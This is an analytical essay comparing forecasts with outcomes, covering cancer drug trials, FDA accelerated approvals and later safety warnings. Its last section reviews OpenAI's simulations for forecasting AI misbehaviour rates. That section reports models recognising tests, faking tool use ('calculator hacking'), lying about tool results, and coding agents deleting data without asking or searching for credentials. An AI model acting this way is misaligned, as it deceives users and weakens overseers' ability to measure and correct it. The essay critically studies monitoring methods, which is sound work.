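Researchers were also too optimistic about newer drugs that help the immune system attack cancer, but less so. In *Optimism Bias in the Design of Phase III Randomized Control Trials*, the planned hazard ratio averaged 0.672 and the observed one averaged 0.738. Researchers planned for a 33% reduction in hazard and got 26%, a log ratio of about +0.22. In 45% of the trials, the effect was at least as large as planned.

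The planned effect is not always the effect researchers expect. Some plan for the smallest effect that would justify using the treatment, and others may choose one that keeps the trial affordable. In the review of 130 trials, nearly two thirds of the protocols had no explanation for the planned effect. Regulators also judge the observed effect, so an optimistic plan does not necessarily make the evidence submitted for approval too optimistic.

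Overestimating a drug's benefit when planning a trial can indirectly inflate the measured benefit, by making the trial too small. A trial with two equal groups needs about 380 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.75. If the true ratio is 0.80, the same trial has only about a 58% chance of a significant result, and it reaches significance only if the observed ratio is below about 0.82. The observed ratios in significant trials would average about 0.75, so these trials would appear to confirm the planned ratio even though it was wrong. Since regulators mostly approve drugs with successful trials, the benefits in approval files will tend to be somewhat too large.

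Researchers can also misjudge how the comparison group will do. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials* gives preliminary results for 45 trials in childhood cancer. The comparison group did better than the researchers had expected in 33 trials and worse in 11. The median difference between the new treatment and the comparison was zero. This error is like a wrong business-as-usual forecast. If researchers had compared the new treatments with their expectations instead of with real patients, many treatments would have looked better than they were.

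### Approval before the benefit is known

Some drugs reach patients before anyone has measured whether they lengthen or improve life. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measurement such as tumour shrinkage. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, after which the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or withdraw it.

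The early evidence is often limited. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to regular approval or withdrew. The main trials behind these approvals had a median of 130 patients, and 90 of the 133 had no comparison group. Tumours rarely shrink on their own, so a trial without a comparison group can show that a drug shrinks them, but not that it helps patients live longer.

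*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of a cancer drug. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%) and neither for 19 (41%). Results for the other seven were still pending after a median of 6.3 years. About half of the approvals with results had a confirmed benefit.

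Whether this counts as overprediction depends on how likely the FDA thought a benefit was. The law requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit but doesn't specify a probability. Officials were well calibrated if they meant a 50% chance, but much too optimistic if they meant 80%. Patients and doctors who take approval to mean that a drug works are making a stronger forecast than the FDA did.

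The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so it must have converted at least nine without evidence of longer survival or better quality of life. Of all 48 conversions of approvals granted from 2013 to 2023, 19 relied on survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Seven relied on tumour response, and the FDA granted one despite a negative trial.

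A confirmatory trial may not test the original prediction. Thirty of the 48 received regular approval for a different use, such as an earlier stage of treatment. Cliff told the American Association for Cancer Research (*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 2024) that trials in different patients can leave important questions unanswered, especially when the result is negative.

Some benefits may take longer to appear. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 indications converted from 1992 to 2021. Twenty-five had evidence of longer survival at conversion, and seven more gained it over a median of five further years, bringing the total to 42%. Longer survival can be hard to prove in slow-growing cancers because patients in both trial groups go on to other treatments. The other 58% therefore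 include drugs with an unproven survival benefit as well as drugs with none.

Conditional cancer drug approvals still awaiting confirmatory results will probably do worse than those that already have them. In Tibau, Hwang and colleagues' *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), conversion to full approval took a median of 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* lists 67 US approvals awaiting confirmation, 18 of which had passed their deadline.

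The number of withdrawals is a poor measure of how many predictions failed. From 1992 to 2022, the FDA granted 167 accelerated approvals for cancer, and 31 had been withdrawn by August 2024. Only 12 of the 31 were withdrawn for lack of benefit alone, while nine had no confirmatory data and ten involved concerns about safety, efficacy or both. A low score for the first trial on a European scale of clinical benefit was a warning sign at approval. It was associated with 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal, although the margin of uncertainty was wide (1.5 to 14.3).

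### From trial patients to ordinary patients

Even when a trial measures a drug's benefit accurately, the drug may help ordinary patients less than trial participants, because ordinary patients are often older and sicker. *Advances in immunotherapy for renal cell carcinoma*, a review of kidney cancer treatment, discusses the common observation that survival is 30–40% shorter in routine care than in trials. The review attributes part of the difference to patients' health and access to care.

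Ordinary patients can have shorter survival than trial patients even if the drug works equally well for both. For example, patients in a trial might live for 20 months with a drug and 16 without it, while ordinary patients live for 12.5 months with it and 10 without it. The drug extends survival by a quarter in both groups, but the gain falls from 4 months to 2.5. A doctor who promised ordinary patients four extra months would overpredict the benefit, despite being right about the relative effect.

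Researchers can measure the benefit itself by "emulating" a trial, which means using medical records to compare patients who got the treatment with similar patients who got the alternative. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (Orcutt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for 11 influential cancer trials, using records from about 280 US clinics. Among patients who met the trials' strict entry rules, the effect measured by hazard ratios was 35% weaker on average than in the trials, and the gain in median survival was 3.0 months shorter. The trials' gains averaged 9.4 months, including some that measured time until the cancer progressed. The benefit in the trials was therefore roughly 1.5 times the benefit in ordinary care, a log ratio of about +0.4.

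They then relaxed the entry rules and divided patients into three equal groups by their predicted risk of death. One survival trial for each of the four cancers in the study shows how much the gain varied:

| Trial | Months gained in trial | Low-risk patients | Medium-risk patients | High-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEYNOTE-189 (lung) | 11.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| CLEOPATRA (breast) | 16.3 | 38.7 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
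| CHAARTED (prostate) | 13.6 | −2.2 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| FIRE-3 (colorectal) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Orcutt and colleagues conclude that low- and medium-risk patients benefited about as much as patients in the trials and that high-risk patients benefited much less. The conclusion about high-risk patients is well supported, since their gain was smaller than in the trial in all 11 cases. But medium-risk patients also gained less than in the trial in 10 of the 11, so the conclusion about low- and medium-risk patients seems too generous. The individual figures are noisy, as the results for low-risk patients with breast and prostate cancer show.

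Two features of the study probably exaggerate the gap. Doctors chose who got each treatment, and the records may not capture all their reasons. Orcutt and colleagues also included only trials that had shown a benefit. Chance would have inflated some of those results, so repeating the trials would probably show smaller effects on average, even in identical patients.

A larger project outside cancer found that drugs did not generally do worse in practice than in trials. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) used US insurance claims to emulate 32 trials, mostly of drugs for diabetes, heart disease, blood clots and lung disease. Among the 29 trial-emulation pairs with a single pooled result expressed as a ratio, the drug looked better in the claims data than in the trial in 16 and worse in 13. Six differences were statistically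 significant, three in each direction.

This is good evidence that moving from trial data to routine data does not automatically shrink the measured benefit. It is weaker evidence about the benefit to ordinary patients, because Wang and Schneeweiss selected patients who resembled those in the trials and mainly counted outcomes while patients were still taking the drug. People who would not have qualified for the trial, or who stopped taking the drug after a month, contributed little to the results.

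*Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 22 studies of how well drugs worked after approval, and its authors judged none to be significantly out of line with the earlier trials. This is the most reassuring evidence but also the weakest, because the studies had no comparison groups and so could not separate a drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway.

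### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial large enough to measure a common benefit can easily be too small to detect a rare harm. If a harm strikes each patient independently with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 1,000. With 130 patients, the median for trials behind the accelerated approvals, the bound is about 1 in 43.

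If 3,000 patients take a drug before approval, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients has about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in any of them. If a million people later took the drug, about 100 of them would suffer the harm. Researchers would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

One case would rarely be enough to blame the drug, unless the illness almost never occurs otherwise. Harms that resemble common illnesses are harder to detect than the rule of three implies. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. That is 50 extra cases per 10,000 patients, so this harm is 50 times as common as the one above. Yet a trial with 1,500 patients in each group would have only about a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

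A trial that ends in months cannot detect a harm that takes years to develop, however many patients it enrols. According to The Hospitalist, Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues noted that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

As with the Lipitor figures, the error comes from reading a correct trial result as a forecast. If a file included the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 alongside "no cases among 3,000 patients", doctors would have a prediction they could check against later data.

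### New warnings after approval

Ross also co-wrote *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), the best-known count of harms that emerged after approval. The study followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted three kinds of event: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications to doctors or the public.

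Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the 222 products (32%) had at least one such event, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years. There were 123 events in all: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. These risks were serious enough for new official action, but the FDA almost never concluded that the product should leave the market.

Downing and colleagues compared the rate of events across types of product while adjusting for other characteristics:

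| Characteristic at approval | Rate of later safety events (1 = no difference) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric treatment | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biological product | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approval close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

In the last row, quicker reviews are associated with fewer missed harms, which is evidence against the idea that haste causes regulators to miss harms. Perhaps the quickest reviews went to drugs with unusually clear evidence, while difficult cases took until the deadline. Regulators can use these associations to decide which drugs to watch closely, but the associations cannot show that a slower review would have found the harm.

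Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied a newer group of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Thirty-six (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 32%, because most of the actions were additions to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six drugs got a new boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an event by the older definition. Fricker, a journalist at ecancer, reported a similar rate of 21.4% for cancer and blood drugs in the earlier group.

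The number of warnings also depends on how closely drugs are studied after approval. When the FDA had required the confirmatory studies to include safety analyses, 12 of 13 drugs had a later safety action, compared with 24 of 39 without that requirement. The FDA may have asked for these analyses because it already suspected a problem. Either way, a lack of warnings doesn't show that a drug is safe if nobody has studied it since approval.

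### Harms missing from published articles

Some harms that occur during trials never reach the journal articles that most doctors read. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of articles with fuller sources such as company reports and trial registries. An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. In the 11 studies that counted adverse events in both versions of the same trials, the articles omitted between 43% and 100% of them (median 64%).

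*Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, a review of trials that combined therapy with the drug MDMA, provides a typical example. For trials with both public registry data and published articles, the registry listed 1,487 non-serious events and 13 serious ones, while the articles listed 661 and nine. All four serious events missing from the articles occurred in patients in the MDMA groups. One was suicidal behaviour, which a doctor would want to know about. Another was cancer that had spread to the nervous system, which the drug is very unlikely to have caused.

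Reports of trials can omit even deaths. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* compares registry entries with journal articles for trials of knee replacement. After the US tightened its rules on registry reporting, only one registry entry left out deaths, but 25 of 32 articles still did. Articles do not always understate harms, however. In hay fever trials, they underreported deaths and serious events but overreported other adverse events, according to *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

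Golder and colleagues found 20 pooled analyses that researchers had run both with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made 15 of the estimates more precise, but usually did not markedly change their direction or statistical significance. This can happen if articles omit similar proportions of the bad reactions in the drug and comparison groups. If 40 of 1,000 patients on a drug and 20 of 1,000 on placebo have a bad reaction, and the article leaves out half of the reactions in each group, the drug still appears to double the risk, but it appears to harm 10 extra patients per 1,000 instead of 20.

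These omissions mislead doctors and reviewers more than regulators, who can usually examine the manufacturer's full data. They are strong evidence that the published record understates harm, but much weaker evidence that approval files do.

### Is a new warning a failed forecast?

A later warning shows that officials changed what they told doctors, but not that they had underpredicted harm. Boxed warnings usually lack the earlier and later rates an auditor would need to calculate a log ratio, and the risk was often already on the label. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* counts 19 new boxed warnings for this class of biological drugs. In 14 of these cases, the FDA had already issued a less prominent warning about the same risk, typically 3.6 years earlier, though some of those earlier warnings may also have come after approval. *Postmarketing safety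 of orphan drugs* reports that severe label changes were uncommon among drugs for rare diseases and mostly reinforced a boxed warning that was there from the start.

Downing and colleagues' method can also miss forecasts that were wrong. If a label lists severe headaches in 5% of patients and the true figure is 10%, the forecast was off by a factor of two. The FDA might still see no need for a new warning, in which case the method would record no error.

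Warnings are also easier to add than to remove. *Safety of up to 140 Daily Applications* (Slade, Lynch and Dickerson, 2025) reports that the FDA added 65 boxed warnings over about a decade and removed nine. If officials require much less evidence to add a warning than to remove one, some mistaken warnings will stay on labels for years, and counting new warnings will overestimate how often the original assessment missed a harm.

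Slade and colleagues describe one such alarm, over Regranex, a gel for foot ulcers in people with diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1997, after trials in which 11 patients developed tumours, split about evenly between users and non-users of the gel. In 2008 the agency added a boxed warning about cancer deaths among people who used three or more tubes. The main evidence was an insurance database in which those patients died of cancer at 5.2 times the rate of similar people. That figure was based on only four deaths among users, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 17.6. European regulators considered the same data inconclusive and asked for a larger study.

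With longer follow-up, the ratio in the insurance data fell to 2.4 and was no longer statistically significant. The larger study compared 6,429 US veterans who had used the gel with the same number who had not. For those who had received at least three tubes, the ratio was 1.0 (interval 0.7 to 1.5). The FDA removed the warning in 2018. Lynch runs the company that makes Regranex and Slade is a consultant to it, so they have an interest in this account, but the veterans' data support it. A count of later warnings would have wrongly included the 1997 assessment as a failure to foresee harm, because the warning itself was mistaken.

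Other drugs besides this gel have had warnings removed. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* follows 37 cancer drugs. The number of boxed warnings rose for ten of them and fell for four: bevacizumab, cabozantinib, panitumumab and ipilimumab.

The most prominent recent removal is much more controversial. In November 2025, the FDA announced that it would take boxed warnings off hormone treatments for menopause, a change affecting more than 20 pills, patches and creams, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Officials cited studies suggesting that the treatment has few risks for women who start it before age 60 and within ten years of their first symptoms. The FDA later said it had approved new labels for a first group of six products, removing cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia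 from the boxed warning.

The FDA argues that the old warning itself caused harm by discouraging women from using hormones, an effective treatment. About 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020, and only about 2 million women of roughly that age had a prescription. These figures don't show how many more women would benefit from hormones or how many the warning discouraged.

Some doctors supported the FDA's decision to remove the boxed warnings from menopause hormone therapies, while others objected to how the agency reached it. The FDA acted on the recommendation of an expert panel it had convened in July (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). The law firm Manatt says in *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* that this panel was informal. The FDA did not hold a formal advisory committee meeting, which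 had until then been its main way of consulting experts on disputed questions. Manatt adds that none of the studies cited for removing the warnings was a large, randomised, placebo-controlled trial. The FDA's later statement does cite randomised studies for the claim that women who start hormone therapy early have fewer fractures and lower mortality.

Other critics disputed claims about specific benefits. Johns Hopkins endocrinologist Adrian Dobs, quoted by AJMC (2025), did not accept that vaginal oestrogen makes women with breast cancer live longer, though she thought women should not be afraid of it.

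Much of the disagreement is about which women the risk estimates apply to. A single warning for all users could overstate the danger for a healthy woman of 52 but be right for a woman who starts treatment at 70 or has a history of certain cancers. According to Consultant360, the American Society of Clinical Oncology warned after the announcement that people who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that act on the whole body, because of the higher risk that the cancer will return.

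## Do forecasts of AI misbehaviour rates match what happens after release?

Most safety scores in an AI system card come from conversations the developer chose because earlier models had handled them badly, so they don't show how often a released model will misbehave. Drug labels, by contrast, at least give doctors side-effect rates from patients roughly like their own. OpenAI has forecast misbehaviour rates for several recent models with a method called deployment simulation, and for GPT-5.4 it compared the forecasts with rates measured after release. The forecasts were informative but typically too low, and overall they were no better than assuming that the rates wouldn't change. They cover only harms, so they can't be used to calculate an optimism gap.

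### Why a test score is not a rate

OpenAI's main test for forbidden content, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models gave poor replies. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this test do not represent average use. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the test's harassment conversations, but only about 0.063% of its replies to ordinary users contained forbidden harassment, a rate more than 300 times lower.

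A reader who knew that the test exaggerates might try to scale the scores down, but no single factor would work. These figures for GPT-5.4 come from Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who studied the method:

| Forbidden content | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Cases per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
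| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed the harassment test three times as often as the sexual content test, yet ordinary users received forbidden sexual content more often than harassment. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both passed every extremism test, but extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 real replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

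Changes in a score can mislead too. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models and described the new ones in a short card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). In one test, an AI model played a difficult user in long conversations about self-harm. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the old model to 9.9% with the new one, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate the difference.

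Tests also cover only the misbehaviour that somebody thought to look for. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it was not tracking "calculator hacking", a new behaviour in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search.

Another problem is that models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classed 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

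This result shows that GPT-5.2 could identify a test when asked, but not how often it thinks about being tested while doing a task. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In tests for deception and cheating, it explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will understate its misbehaviour. Difficult prompts make the results overstate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

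### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation replaces the special prompts with a random sample of what users recently asked. For a new model, OpenAI's researchers follow five steps:

1. They sample conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any that matter to their list of known kinds.
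4. An AI grader with fixed instructions labels each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given label becomes the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

So if the grader finds harassment in 73 of 200,000 regenerated replies, the forecast is 36.5 per 100,000.

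The method relies on people asking the new model for much the same things as they asked the old one. It also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it misses how a user and the new model would influence each other over many messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating several messages did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The same grader measures both the forecast rate and the rate after release. If it misses half of all harassment both times, the two rates can match even though both are half the true rate. For behaviours such as inventing facts, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so its accuracy depends on that reasoning being honest and legible.

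The sample leaves out users who do not let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The same exclusions apply before and after release, so the comparison is still fair, but the rate across all users could differ.

The simulated conversations look like real ones to GPT-5.2, which classed 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so other methods are needed to assess the risk of very rare disasters.

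When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the audit in the third step found calculator hacking, the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, found in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and revised ones on 20 April, after the release. The outcomes come from about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March. These conversations predate the revised forecasts, but the researchers state that none of them looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

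Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate. The researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. They checked nine kinds of forbidden content across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 27 rates, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

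The simulation's advantage over the older test is smaller than it looks from these percentages. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model had failed the test and the scores could not change. Judging from the published results, the simulation was right on eight of the 14 smaller changes and Challenging Prompts on nine. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. For that release, the simulation was right on all four large changes and Challenging Prompts on two.

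To test the forecast rates themselves, the researchers scored them against two alternatives. If the grader finds K cases in N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is:

score = −[K ln(p) + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score means that the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. Common behaviours affect the average most, because they have more cases.

The first alternative converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates, using the past relationship between the two for each kind of content. The simulation scored better for six of the nine kinds. But the alternative was a weak baseline, because the researchers had only three earlier models to estimate each relationship from. For help with non-violent crime, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 11.4.

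The other alternative assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). A few behaviours account for most of this result:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate per 100,000 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
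| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The simulation correctly predicted that its rate would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and that rate rose by a fifth. The gain in score from the first forecast (0.00097) nearly offset the loss from the second (0.00100), and calculator hacking added a further loss of 0.00057.

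The researchers had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. They corrected the error after seeing the outcomes. The correction made their own method look worse, and they reported only the corrected analysis as their main result.

OpenAI emphasises the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since these are the most important to predict. The simulation beat the no-change forecast for eight of these 11 behaviours, and for three of the other nine. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because their rates changed.

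The study's published rates can be used to calculate how often the simulation was right about direction when it predicted a large change, though the study does not report this. Eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight were right about the direction. The other three predicted large falls in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, all of which became more common. A developer who relied on these three forecasts would have been falsely reassured. Comparing two simulations, as the researchers did for their direction test, would have avoided the harassment error, because the simulated rates for the two models were almost the same (37.6 and 36.5).

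To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations that users later had with GPT-5.4. This removed any error from changes in what people asked. Most of the largest errors remained, including the one for calculator hacking, so these errors must have come mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

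Across all 20 behaviours and three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. The reported correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and measured rates was 0.91. This shows that the simulation's forecasts can separate common behaviours from rare ones, but it doesn't rule out bias, because forecasts that were exactly half of every measured rate would have a correlation of 1.

### Which way the errors lean

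The study's tables give the forecast and measured rates, so readers can calculate the log ratios themselves. The calculations below use those rates and do not appear in the study.

For GPT-5.4, 12 forecasts were too low, seven were too high, and one matched to the first decimal place. The mean log ratio is −0.39, so the typical forecast (the geometric mean) was 0.68 times the measured rate. Without calculator hacking, it was 0.78 times. The median forecast was 0.84 times the measured rate. Adding up all 20 rates gives a forecast of 1,222 cases per 100,000 replies and a measured total of 1,444, so the total was 15% too low. Most of that shortfall comes from fabricated facts. (Some replies may count more than once, since a single reply can misbehave in several ways.)

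All of these measures suggest that the forecasts underpredicted harm, but the evidence is not strong. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would happen about 36% of the time. A signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each error, gives a probability just under 5%. Excluding calculator hacking raises this to about 8%.

The nine kinds of forbidden content allow the same calculation for three releases:

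| Release | Too low | Too high | Equal | Typical forecast ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All three | 18 | 8 | 1 | 0.73 |

A split as uneven as 18 to 8 would happen by chance about 8% of the time. This result does not independently confirm the first, because both include the nine GPT-5.4 forecasts.

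Even that 8% makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the forecasts within a release are not independent either. They share the same model, conversations and simulation. If the simulation made a model misbehave slightly less than it does in ChatGPT, many forecasts would be too low at once. Counting each release as one case leaves three cases. The forecasts were too low on average in all three, but chance alone would put three errors on the same side a quarter of the time.

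Some errors are too consistent to be explained by small samples. For example, the harassment forecast was between 52% and 58% of the measured rate in all three releases. But the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000, drawn from about 200,000 conversations, rests on only two or three cases, so a large error could easily be luck.

A general rise in misbehaviour explains part of the underprediction. Thirteen of the 20 behaviours became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change would also have been too low in most cases, typically 0.86 times the measured rate. The simulation's forecasts were typically even lower, even though it used the new model.

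The simulation predicted rates much more accurately than Challenging Prompts did. Seven of the nine estimates from Challenging Prompts were too low, and the typical one was about 0.4 times the measured rate, compared with 0.75 times for the simulation on the same content. Using simulation instead of test scores therefore seems to have reduced the underprediction of harm without eliminating it.

### Forecasts in later system cards

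OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It drew on conversations with GPT-5.4 to forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". It expected users to see fewer violations than forecast, because the simulation left out the separate safeguards that block some replies.

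OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that it could not fairly validate its April forecasts. It had changed the simulation so much that the rates it now measured for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with them. It promised to make validation a priority for future cards.

Such changes can greatly affect the forecasts. In the new card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of its April forecast for GPT-5.5. But when it simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the change in how OpenAI measured harassment, and a reader who compared the two cards would wrongly conclude that the new model was far better behaved.

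OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's replies in the model's past conversations and compared them with its real replies, instead of validating a forecast. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deceptive and similar behaviour. These results are good, but the comparison tests only how realistic the simulation is. Forecasts can also be wrong because users change what they ask once they have a new model, and the comparison excludes that source of error.

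In the card, OpenAI mainly predicted changes between the two models. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health to fall by roughly 40%. It treated a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many behaviours at once, so one or two of the reported changes may be noise. OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in the simulation, but the GPT-5.4 simulation had missed about 95% of that behaviour, so this result is reassuring only if the later fixes worked.

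OpenAI has also forecast how its models will behave as coding agents for its own staff. This is harder to simulate because an agent runs commands, edits files and contacts other systems. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to forecast, so they have another AI model imitate the tools' responses. The imitating model has access to the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and a read-only connection to network services.

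Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 past coding tasks. They showed an AI judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

The coding simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5. A reasonable user would not expect these actions and would strongly object to them, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored real use by its staff. Among the results in the later cards, this is the closest to a successful validation. It is weaker evidence than the GPT-5.4 study because some of the simulated tasks came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI did not describe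 a forecast fixed in advance.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse on one measure, searching more often for passwords and other credentials.

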